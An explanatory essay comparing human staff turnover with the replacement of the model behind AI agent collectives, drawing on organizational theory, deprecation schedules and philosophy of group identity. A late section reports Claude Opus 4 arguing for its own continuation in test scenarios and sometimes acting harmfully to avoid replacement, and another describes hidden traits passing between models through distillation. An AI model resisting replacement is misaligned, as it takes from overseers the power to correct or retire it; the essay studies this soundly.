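# Human staff turnover and wholesale model replacement in AI collectives: what carries a group's goals when its members change

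## What staff turnover and model replacement each change

Staff turnover happens when people leave an organization and others take their places. An AI collective is a group of AI agents that share long-running work, with roles, messages and common files. In model replacement, an operator exchanges the language model that runs these agents for another one. Both changes put new members into old positions, which raises the question of whether the group will keep pursuing the same goals. Sociologists and economists have studied that question in human organizations for decades, but research on AI collectives is much newer.

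Two hypothetical teams of twenty each maintain a hospital's booking software, and each has a standing goal of never losing a patient's booking, even when that delays a release. One team is human. It loses one member a month, whom the hospital replaces at once, so its turnover is a heavy 60 percent a year. If departures are random, about eleven of the original twenty remain after one year and about one after five years, and the last leaves after six years on average. But every newcomer joins nineteen colleagues who already work there. They explain why the team rehearses a data recovery on Fridays and complain when the newcomer skips it, and before long the newcomer complains when others skip it.

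The other team consists of twenty AI agents that all run on one model. One night the operator changes a setting that switches them all to a new model. In the morning, twenty new agents take up the same roles with the same instructions, task list, code and message archive. None of them has worked there before, and no old agent is left to ask. They can read everything the old agents wrote down, far faster than a new employee could. But if the old agents were reluctant to release code after little testing and never wrote that down, the new agents will be reluctant only if their model happens to have the same tendency.

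### Terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, including commands that operate other software. Its weights are the numbers that its developer sets by training and that determine how it responds. They normally stay fixed while the model is in use. An instance is one running copy of the model, and its context is the text available to it, such as instructions, messages, and files it has read. Instances of the same model have identical weights and differ only in their contexts. An external store is anything outside the group's members that outlasts them, such as notes, code, archives, or a rule that software enforces.

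A disposition is how a member tends to act and interpret instructions before anyone supplies notes. A model's disposition is in its weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. The company's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added resets to the harness, the software that runs the model. They later used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and they present the case as a warning that assumptions about one model's habits can become outdated when a new model replaces it.

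A group agent is a group organized well enough that one can sensibly credit it with its own goals and judgments, and with acting on them. Goal continuity means that the group keeps pursuing the same goals after its members change, whether or not it keeps its skills or name. If the hospital team began to put release dates ahead of bookings, it would have lost its goal, even if it kept its name and wrote better code than ever. It could also forget how to restore a backup but keep its goal by still holding up every doubtful release. Philosophers disagree about whether a group that loses every member at once remains the same group, but an observer can check for goal continuity without settling that question.

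### Two kinds of turnover among AI agents

A person who leaves a job takes both their dispositions and their memories with them. An AI agent can lose one and keep the other. In instance turnover, an instance ends and a new one of the same model takes over, so the context is lost but the weights stay the same. In model replacement, the weights change, but the files may stay.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, represent an agent as a triple (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ the external state (a role description, memories, standing rules) and P the protocol, meaning the task and the form in which the agent receives it. A fresh session runs the same triple again, while a model transition replaces M to give (M′, Σ, P). They count a change in behavior as drift only if it exceeds the variation between two runs of the same triple,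 which is a sensible test because models rarely answer exactly the same way twice.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) draw the same distinction in scenarios given to language models. In one, a maintainer ends the running process and a new process with the same weights takes over its work. In another, the maintainer installs a different checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and deletes every copy of the old one. Hao and Ho also treat the goal as distinct from both the process and the weights. By their definition, any system that pursues the same objective carries the goal, whatever its weights or history. Goal continuity in a group requires something close to this.

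Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had models play small text games with hidden rules, either as one agent that played eight rounds or as a chain of eight agents that played one round each. When each new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent. When each agent inherited only a 300-character note, the chain finished at the level the single agent had reached after about four rounds. In these games, then, instance turnover reduced performance only when memory was lost.

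Kang and colleagues compared restarting a model with replacing it. They gave three models the same persona and memories and ran them through 96 workplace scenarios in which someone pushed back against the agent's decision. Restarting the same model changed its rate of compliance with the rules by less than one percentage point, which is within the range of chance. Between models, the rate differed by 3.3 points for one pair, 2.5 for another and 0.7 for the third. Only the two larger differences were distinguishable from chance, one of them barely. The differences were small, and all three models complied in more than nine runs out of ten, but the results show that the same persona and memories do not guarantee the same conduct.

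One reason is that a file's effect depends on the model reading it. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) sorts the changeable parts of an agent into layers, from the original training through self-descriptions and memory files to later changes in the weights. Tallam observes that editing a self-description alters an instruction, while changing the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". The hospital's rule against risky releases may survive word for word but be read by a model that judges risk differently. Goyal and Ray (2026) describe the same situation in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* A memory store may grow for months or years while the models using it change much sooner, so after an upgrade the new model reads what the old one wrote.

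Handing over the full context does not transfer a model's internal state. As a model reads, it computes internal values that its next words depend on, and only that model can use them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as one mind in a language model, points out that a new model taking over mid-sentence receives the words so far but not the internal state behind them. If the old model was steering toward a particular next word, the new one has to guess it.

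In a human team, habits persist because the colleagues who remain keep them up. Among AI agents, some habits come from the model's weights and are lost when the model is replaced, while others can pass to the new model through the record of past work. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping and travel-planning tasks and gave the new model the old one's transcripts. The new model tended to adopt the old one's ways of reasoning and searching. A larger model that normally mentioned budgets and double-checked its work did both much less after it inherited a smaller model's history. Much of this imitation disappeared when the researchers passed on summaries instead of transcripts. Habits can therefore survive a wholesale replacement if someone keeps the raw record and the new members read it.

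The table shows how each of the three kinds of change affects these carriers, the things that can preserve a goal when members change. The outside overseers are the people who own, instruct or inspect the group without belonging to it.

| Carrier | A person leaves | Instance turnover | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Leave with the person; the newcomer brings others | Stay, because the weights stay | Change in every agent that runs on the model |
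| Private memory | Leaves, apart from what the person taught or wrote down | Ends with the context, apart from what the instance saved | Usually ends too, though a saved transcript may pass to the new model |
| Shared habits | Stay with the remaining colleagues | Stay if they come from the weights or from files; otherwise only other running instances keep them | Stay only if the new model shares them or picks them up from the record |
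| External stores | Stay | Stay | May stay, with a new reader |
| Outside overseers | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The columns describe typical cases, and what goes into "private memory" depends on the system's design. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for teams of coding agents. Replacing a member clears its memory, workspace, commitments and accumulated experience. The shared code can remain, and the rules the team has adopted do remain. Those rules attach to roles, so if the team requires a reviewer to check certain changes, the duty falls on whichever agent now holds that role.

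Overseers appear in every column as a constant, but they can't observe all the other carriers equally well. Tallam rates a self-description file as highly observable, since a reviewer can read it, compare versions and undo an edit, but rates weights as very hard to observe except through behavior. Replacing the model changes the weights and leaves the file as it was, so an overseer who checks only the files won't see the change.

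### Why organizations outlast their people

The standard explanation of how human organizations survive staff turnover begins with routines. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, as the counterpart of an individual's skills. They later co-wrote *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005), which describes routines as repositories of what an organization can do. On this account, a firm retains a procedure because people keep carrying it out. AcaWiki's summary of the 1982 book adds that routines ultimately reside in the knowledge of individuals. A firm can keep its routines after losing any one of these people, but the theory doesn't show that it could after losing all of them at once.

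Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, define routines broadly to include rules, procedures and technologies, as well as the beliefs and cultures that support or contradict the formal rules. These routines can survive "considerable turnover in individual actors" because they pass on the lessons of experience to people who never had the experience. Organizations record such lessons in files, rule books, standards of good professional practice, the stories members tell and a shared sense of how things are done. Newcomers absorb them through training, imitation and apprenticeship. Levitt and March cite the police, where most recruits come to act and believe as officers do, even when they joined for different reasons.

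The same paper describes when this fails. Those who would teach newcomers may lack the time or standing to do it, especially when many arrive at once. Newcomers may bring the norms of a strong profession with them, or the organization may be too spread out to enforce its own norms. Many newcomers arriving at once most closely resembles model replacement, although Levitt and March had in mind an organization that kept at least some old members.

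James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) sorted organizational memory by where it is stored: in individuals, in culture, in the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, in the organization's structure and in its physical workplace, with external archives as a further source. Researchers now apply the idea to AI. *Mem++* (2026), which proposes a memory system for organizations, starts from a company record that people and AI agents write together. When a decision in such a record overturns an earlier one, it usually appears in a new document, and the old document stays in place. A newcomer who has only the record must work out which decision still holds.

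Herbert Simon was more skeptical of talk about organizations learning and remembering. In *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (Simon 1989, published in *Organization Science* in 1991), he insists that all learning takes place in individual heads, so an organization learns only when its members learn or when it takes in new members who know something it did not. Since most of an organization's memory is in heads and only a little is on paper, Simon called turnover "a great enemy of long-term organizational memory". He thought that putting expertise into software would make that memory less vulnerable.

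Simon's remark fits AI collectives surprisingly well. The weights stay fixed while agents work, unless someone trains them further, so whatever an agent learns on the job exists only in its context until the agent writes it down. Model replacement corresponds to Simon's other route, taking in new members, except that the whole team changes at once.

Simon also described how a goal can belong to an organization rather than a person. He defined a role as a set of premises for making decisions, covering where to look for facts, which goals to apply and how to reason from them. Whoever takes over the role takes over the premises, but the effort needed to teach them varies greatly. The US Forest Service could hire graduates of forestry schools who already held its values, whereas a university with an unusual idea of education had to re-educate each new teacher. For an AI collective, the effort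 similarly depends on how far its goal is from what the new model already tends to do. A new model probably needs little teaching to write code that passes its tests, but it may need a lot to delay releases for the sake of a rare lost booking.

Simon described an experiment to show that a pattern can outlive the people who carry it. One group of five learns to send all messages through a central member, while another group of five learns to pass them around a circle. The experimenter then lets everyone talk to everyone and swaps one pair of members between the groups every few rounds, until each group consists entirely of people from the other. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern. He believed that someone had run the experiment but could not find the publication, so his paper presents the result only as a prediction. The prediction also depends on the pace of the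 swaps. Each swap leaves four people who use the group's pattern and one who has to adapt. If all five changed places at once, the newcomers would bring their old pattern and find nobody using a different one.

### Three differences and three possible answers

Unlike ordinary staff turnover, model replacement can change every member of a group on the same day. The members can also be copies of one another, so one change in disposition reaches all of them. There may be no period when new members work alongside old ones and can learn from them. How often these conditions hold depends on how developers retire models and how operators switch between them.

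These differences may make goals easier to keep, because the new agents can all read the same complete record on their first day and goals do not have to pass through a long series of retellings. They could also make goals harder to keep, because nobody remains to teach the newcomers or to object when they stray, and copies are likely to stray in the same direction.

If a group's goals depend on what it has stored outside its members, the pace of replacement matters little. Some engineers already build on that assumption. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a lasting agent as its recorded identity, its memory, and its code, prompts, tools and policies, and treats the model as a replaceable part. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from one company's model to another's with its identity record, memories and task history intact. They do not claim that it behaved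 the same way afterwards.

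## How AI models are replaced in practice

Most operators of AI collectives use models that run on a developer's computers, and do not hold the weights themselves. Their software sends requests to these models through an interface called an API. When the developer stops serving a model, every customer has to switch to another. Developers publish schedules for these retirements, which show how suddenly customers have to switch.

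### Retirement dates and notice periods

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes deprecated models, which still work but will be retired, from retired ones, to which all requests fail. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. When a model reaches its retirement date, Google often redirects requests for it to a newer model instead of letting them fail.

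| Model | Notice | End of service | Days between | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | Refused |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
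| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | 11 | Go to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Requests for Argon were due to be redirected only nine weeks after its general release. Google's release notes show that Gemini 3.7 Flash was replaced even sooner. It came out on August 13, 2026, and by October 8, eight weeks later, requests for it were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

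Refusing requests to a retired model affects a group's goals very differently from redirecting them to another model. If the hospital's twenty agents had still been set to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, they would have stopped, and someone would have had to choose a successor. A team set to Gemini 4 Argon would keep working after December 15 with twenty new members, even if nobody at the hospital had read the announcement. Google Cloud, which serves the same family of models to businesses, also offers names that always point to the newest stable version. An operator who uses such a name has agreed in advance to replacements without knowing when they will happen.

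Some removals are unscheduled. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) also reports that the government pulled Fable 5 that month. Both models were back on Anthropic's active list by December, but a collective that depended on either had to manage without it in the meantime.

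Retiring a model can also remove what an operator relied on to carry its goals. Some operators fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples so that its weights reflect how they want the work done. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with the base model under it. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs through OpenAI's self-service platform, so they can't fine-tune a successor there. Instructions stored outside a model outlast it only if the host keeps the storage running. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for a feature that stored customers' reusable prompts, and told them to move the text into their own code.

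### Whether everyone has to change at once

A retirement date is the deadline for moving the last agent, and the others can move earlier. Old and new models usually run side by side for weeks or months beforehand, and in early December 2026 Anthropic listed sixteen active models. With 60 days' notice, the hospital could switch one of its twenty agents every three days. Each new agent except the last would then join a team that still contained old ones. At three switches every two days, the hospital could finish even within Google's two weeks for Argon.

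An operator may have less time to compare the old and new models than the retirement notice suggests. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, so an operator can't add the old model to a comparison after that point. Availability also depends on where the operator buys the service. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and when OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT in February and March 2026, it kept them available through its API.

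Many model changes have no deadline. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* notes that teams also change models for better capability, lower cost, faster answers or a longer context. These teams can choose when and how quickly to switch. The easiest option is to switch every agent at once with a single setting. The formal models of gradual and simultaneous replacement address how this might harm the group.

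An operator can also avoid depending on a single model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a software environment in which six agents do scientific research together. Three run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Since each company sets its own retirement dates, one retirement would normally replace between one and three of the six agents. The remaining agents would know the project and could answer questions about it. But they would not have the same dispositions as the agents that left, so a mixed team gains this protection by giving up some uniformity.

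### What copies have in common

Copies share their weights but do not all behave alike. The operator may tell one to write code and another to review it. Their contexts diverge as soon as they read different files or receive different messages. Chance plays a part too. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, the software usually picks it with probability

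*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins. A higher temperature gives the others more of a chance. One different word early on may lead an agent to open a different file, and from then on it is working from different information.

Operators could once adjust this randomness to make copies more or less varied. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones in July 2026. Anthropic removed all three from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and advises customers to guide behavior through prompts instead. That leaves roles and contexts as the main tools for making copies differ.

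How well a group's goals persist depends as much on the kind of variation as on the amount. Suppose each of the hospital's twenty agents has a 10 percent chance of approving a risky release in a given week. That makes two approvals a week on average, with chance deciding which agents make them. In a comparable human team, replacing one member with a newcomer whose chance is 30 percent raises the average from 2 to 2.2. Replacing the model that runs all twenty agents with one that has the same 30 percent chance raises it to 6. The agents' random choices may still be independent of one another, but every agent is now more likely to approve a risky release.

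Switching copies one at a time delays the change in a team's habits but doesn't prevent it, because the new agents all run on the same model and bring the same habits. Halfway through the changeover, half the team shares them. Human newcomers differ in their habits, some cautious and some not, and the old members can correct each in turn.

Kang and colleagues' restarts suggest that copies with the same instructions and memories stay close together on average. Longer work leaves more room for divergence, and Station's designers took steps to encourage it. They give agents roles that stress different research styles, such as analytical or creative. They also make agents stop periodically to assess their own work. In the prompts for these sessions, the designers ask whether an agent is merely following the trend set by the others and warn of "attractor tasks", which absorb agents' effort but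 seldom lead to discoveries. The designers evidently did not expect separate contexts alone to keep agents from converging, even across three models.

### Substitutes for mentoring

Developers and operators have several partial substitutes for the teaching that a new employee gets from colleagues.

The simplest approach is to run both models for a while. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. Anthropic likewise recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. The operator learns about the new model this way, but the new model doesn't learn anything from the old one. Running both becomes closer to mentoring if the old agents review the new agents' work and their comments stay in the new agents' context or files. The hospital could, for instance, keep the old reviewers for a month after replacing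 the agents that write the code.

A developer can go further and train the new model on text that the old one wrote, a method known as distillation. The new model, called the student, learns to imitate the old one, called the teacher. The student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which they filtered to remove anything else. A student trained on those sequences named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before the training.

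The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model (the same weights before the training that made them different), which matters a great deal for succession. When Cloud and colleagues paired models with different bases, the preference generally failed to transfer.

A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let the shared starting weights be *θ*, and let the teacher's weights be *θ* + *εd*, where *d* is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and *ε* is a small number. For any input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *εJd*. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *εJ*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of that direction with *d* is *ε*‖*Jd*‖², which can't be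 negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher's trait, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because its starting weights and *J* are different.

Even with a shared base, the transfer depends on the training method. Du and Chung had Station's agents research subliminal learning. The agents used a common technique that leaves the student's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity is measured by its rank. As the rank rose, a preference for cats transferred more strongly at first, then more weakly. At a rank where the transfer had failed, the agents restored it by training only the model's early layers. Lawrence Feng argued in July 2026 that the effect occurs at every rank given the right learning rate and enough data.

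Developers often don't disclose whether a successor shares its predecessor's base model. If it does, distillation could pass on dispositions that no one wrote down, including unwanted ones; otherwise the successor will probably inherit only what the old model's outputs display. The developer usually makes this choice, because the hospital's operator cannot retrain a model whose weights it doesn't hold unless the developer sells that as a service.

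Developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI has a Model Spec, and both companies use these documents in training successive models. The documents work rather like the forestry schools in Simon's example, because new models arrive having already been taught some of the right values. How closely each new model resembles the last depends on how much the developer revises the document and how well the training works. Experiments on whether goals pass to a new model measure the changes that remain despite this training. A constitution may include general values such as honesty and care, but it will not mention practices specific to one group, such as the hospital's recovery rehearsals on Fridays.

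### Preserved weights and retirement interviews

A retired model can, in principle, be restored exactly as it was if its weights are kept. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

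A developer can store a retired model's weights without letting customers use the model. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception by keeping it available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model, and others can request access through the API. The company made no such promise for its other models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. An operator with that kind of access could give the old model an unclear case and see what it would have done, if the operator had also saved the context the old agents worked with.

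In 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing each model before retiring it. The company asks about the model's development and use, records any preferences about future models, and stores the transcript with the weights. It does not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then provided both. Claude Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter.

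These interviews are of very little use as a handover between members of a working group. The instance that Anthropic interviews has the same weights as the hospital's agents but has never seen the hospital's files. It could reveal a general tendency toward caution, but it couldn't explain why the team once held back a particular release. The operator would have to ask its own agents about that before switching them off.

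The commitments also respond to a safety problem. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions. An outgoing member that cares about its successor's values might help a group keep its goals, or it might obstruct a replacement that the overseers want. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models show much less aversion to deprecation than older ones, but suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic's training worked as intended, since the company had said that part of the solution was to train models to view such situations more positively.

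### How Station hands work on

Station's handover between agents is more thorough than any of the developers' measures. In each tick, Station's unit of time, every agent receives an observation and responds. A run lasts 300 ticks, but an agent can stay for at most 150 and may choose to leave from age 90. When one leaves, the system starts a new agent on the same model, so this is instance turnover rather than model replacement.

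The newcomer may start fresh or join a lineage, a series of agents that run on the same model and share a name and private notes. An agent that takes over from Noesis II becomes Noesis III and can read everything Noesis I and Noesis II left in their records. The departing agent can also write its descendant's role, which becomes part of the descendant's standing instructions. Du and Chung found that roles written this way often gave more specific guidance than the generic roles used at the start.

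For its first 20 ticks the newcomer works alone. It can read its lineage's records, but it can't read other agents' papers and discussions or exchange messages with them. After that it gains access to the shared rooms. This is roughly the reverse of a human organization, where a newcomer meets colleagues first and may never open the archive. Starting alone protects the lineage's own approach from the majority's influence when the newcomer knows least. The predecessor has already gone, so a newcomer puzzled by a note can't ask its author. There is no overlap within a lineage, but other lineages provide it later.

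The basic rules don't stagger departures. All six agents start together, so if all stayed as long as they could, they would reach the age limit at the same tick. One exception is the Supervisor, which has a much longer age limit. It runs on GPT-5.5 and holds the other agents to their chosen research directions for at least 60 ticks. When a Supervisor leaves, the system replaces it with an existing agent that has already published a paper, rather than with the Supervisor's descendant, so the new Supervisor knows how the group works.

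Station recovered 62.7 percent of the withheld findings of three published papers, against 15.4 percent for an OpenAI system in which one agent directs the others. Du and Chung also tested Station without both the Supervisor and the periodic self-assessments. On one task, recovery fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the average research project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. Both versions kept the lineages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lineages contributed. The measure of project length also covers only the time before an agent leaves, so it can't show whether Noesis III continued what Noesis II had been trying to find out.

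Every 50 ticks, each agent in Station spends three turns reviewing its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. For those turns, GPT-5.5 replaces the agent's usual model, while the context stays the same. Du and Chung switch models because they had found GPT agents more rigorous and more neutral in judging research.

### What is built in and what operators choose

All the agents in a group that runs on a single model have identical weights, so replacing that model changes the disposition of them all. But the operator chooses whether to use a single model for the whole group. Station, for example, uses a mixture of models.

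Replacing all the agents at once and leaving no overlap between old and new are also mostly choices. An operator that has notice of a model's retirement can switch agents one by one, keep some old ones as reviewers and have the others write instructions for their successors. An operator that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers faces no retirement date. Customers of an API have less freedom, because the developer decides how much notice they get, whether requests to the retired model fail or go to another model, and whether the old model remains available to anyone.

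The hospital therefore did not have to switch its agents overnight, but it could not have spread the changeover over years, as happened with its human team. With Anthropic's minimum notice, it could have kept the last old agent for 60 days.

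## Philosophical arguments about groups that lose every member at once

A court of nine judges has a standing goal that nobody should go to prison under an unclear law. In one version of the story, the judges retire one at a time over nine years, so each successor joins eight sitting judges. In the other, a plane crash kills all nine, and the government appoints nine successors a month later. Both versions end with nine new judges who have the same rules of procedure and the same archive of rulings. The crash resembles an operator switching a whole AI collective to a new model overnight.

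As with the hospital's booking team, it is one question whether this is still the same court, and others whether it has the same goal and the same skills. The goal could even outlast the court if a parliament abolished it and created another, under a new name, whose judges protected defendants just as the old ones did. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, separates similar questions for a single AI system, arguing that its goals, its stated positions and its role can fail independently. In Natangelo's account, a system keeps a goal if it pursues it until it achieves or openly revises it. By that standard, a court that slides into a different reading without noticing has lost its goal, while one that overrules an old decision and explains why has revised its course openly.

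### Whether it is the same court

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Peter French called a group an aggregate if, like a lynch mob, it is nothing more than the particular people in it. He called a group a conglomerate if, like a university or an army, its identity doesn't depend on a fixed list of people. French later described corporations as conglomerates durable and integrated enough to count as moral persons. A court is a conglomerate, so it can remain the same court after all nine judges are replaced, but French's definition leaves open whether it can still exist during a month with no judges.

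Gabriel Uzquiano argued in 2004 that a court can't be identical to its judges. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (López de Sa, 2007) quotes the argument and then attacks it. In the argument's example, the US Senate appoints all the Supreme Court justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. If each body were the set of its members, the two would be one body. Yet the Court can be in session when the Committee isn't, and only the Court has the power to interpret the Constitution. Uzquiano concluded that groups are a distinct kind of thing, which people compose for a time, a view that doesn't tie a court to any particular nine people.

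López de Sa replies that the same reasoning would count one person as two. Suppose the Committee elects the Chief Justice as its head. The Chief Justice and the head of the Committee chair different sessions and have different powers, but few people would conclude that they are two beings. "The Supreme Court" may work like "the Chief Justice", referring to whoever holds the position at the time. If so, it refers to nobody after the crash and to nine other people a month later. Only the positions and their rules then survive the crash or the retirements. Richardson (2022), in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, also resists Uzquiano's conclusion, but offers a psychological explanation of why there seem to be two bodies: people perceive conflicting social norms as governing them.

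In *What are groups?*, Katherine Ritchie argues that a group exists only when members occupy the positions in its structure, which is like a diagram with a dot for each position and lines for the relations between positions. The court therefore lasts through the retirements, provided that each successor arrives promptly, but stops existing for a month after the crash. A structuralist could add that the same court comes back when the new judges take their seats. For an AI collective, this account implies that whether positions are left empty matters more than how quickly the members change. If an operator's software starts each new agent before it shuts down the old one, the positions are never empty, and the group persists even if every member changes within minutes.

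Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, goes further and argues that a group can exist with no members. Costigan points out that the American presidency continued to exist between Kennedy's assassination and Johnson's swearing-in, and holds that the Supreme Court would likewise survive if all nine justices retired before anyone replaced them. Two basketball teams illustrate the difference between a group that stops existing and one that only lacks members. One university disbands its team in a budget crisis and re-establishes it later, so the team stops existing and then returns. At another, every player graduates in the spring while the coach recruits for the fall. That team lasts through the summer without players because of the intentions of people who aren't on it.

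For an AI collective, those people are the operators. If they switch off every agent on Friday and intend to start new ones on Monday, Costigan's account implies that the collective still exists over the weekend. One could object that only the institution survives, not the group. Costigan answers that clubs and franchises are organized groups too and could also lose everyone, including the owner.

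Other philosophers doubt that one rule fits every group. Brian Epstein argues that different kinds of group have different conditions for existing, which can depend on facts outside their members. For a court, those facts include the law that created it. Costigan notes that both Epstein and Uzquiano find empty groups plausible without arguing for them. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, adds that a group's structure can make particular members necessary. Simon and Garfunkel could not replace Garfunkel and remain the same duo. A particular model might likewise be necessary to an AI collective if a regulator had approved the collective only with that model.

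All these accounts assume that it is clear who the members are. For AI, *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems understand their own identity, lists several candidates, including the weights, a persona that could run on different weights, a single conversation, and a lineage of successive models. Replacing the model is like the plane crash if the members are sets of weights, but like the same nine judges growing older if they are lineages. The choice can therefore affect whether it counts as the same group, even if its rulings stay the same.

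Outsiders often ask whether a group is still the same one because they want to know whether to trust it. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that a good reputation can't settle this for language model agents, because a change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory may alter how it acts. They recommend protocols that constrain agents in advance. The court's reputation is similarly unreliable after the crash, because the judges who earned it are dead.

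### What members add to the structure

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group can have beliefs and goals of its own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. An empty court can't act, so even if Costigan is right that it exists, it isn't an agent until the new judges arrive.

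A group's judgment can differ from that of every member. Suppose a conviction should stand only if the law was clear, the defendant broke it and the trial was fair. Three of the nine judges think the law was unclear, another three think the defendant didn't break it, and the last three think the trial was unfair. All nine would therefore overturn the conviction if they voted on it directly. But each condition has the support of the other six judges, so the conviction stands if they vote on the conditions separately.

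The ruling thus depends on both the procedure and the judges' views, so nine successors who inherit the procedure may still reach the opposite result. When the members are copies that see a case the same way, either procedure gives the answer each would give alone. The voting rule then does little to preserve the group's goal, because the copies' shared disposition determines nearly every outcome. Giving the copies different information or duties would restore some of the rule's influence.

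List also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI systems. Their "hardware" is people and their organization, while a robot's is electronic. Even if agency can run on different hardware, replacing all nine judges differs from moving a program to a new computer, because a working computer runs the program as written, whereas judges have beliefs and goals of their own. List accepts that what a group does depends on what its members do within its structure. The comparison also fails for AI collectives, whose members are electronic but still interpret their instructions.

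List treats success in predicting something as an agent as evidence that it is one. An observer could test goal continuity in the same way, by assuming that the new judges have the old goal, predicting their rulings in new cases and counting how often the predictions fail. Asking the judges what their goal is would be less reliable. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an agent can describe itself correctly even when the commitments it describes aren't all active at the moment it acts. Each commitment may appear somewhere in a day's work, but that doesn't show that they jointly governed any single decision.

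### Why copying might make goals easier to keep

If the government could have restored the nine dead judges from backups, the court would have had no succession problem. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies that could copy their best engineers, including their tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), and whole teams that already work well together. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on why successful corporations don't clone themselves. He argues that they consist of people, who can't be copied, so a corporation may fail even to reproduce itself over time, and it ages. Patel is only 25 percent confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

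Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world where the workers are software emulations of human brains. Employers copy a trained worker as often as they like and keep earlier versions in storage. Hanson expected these minds to still age in one sense, becoming less flexible as they gained experience, so employers would eventually retire each one and start again from a younger copy. Language models avoid this because each new instance starts from the same fixed weights.

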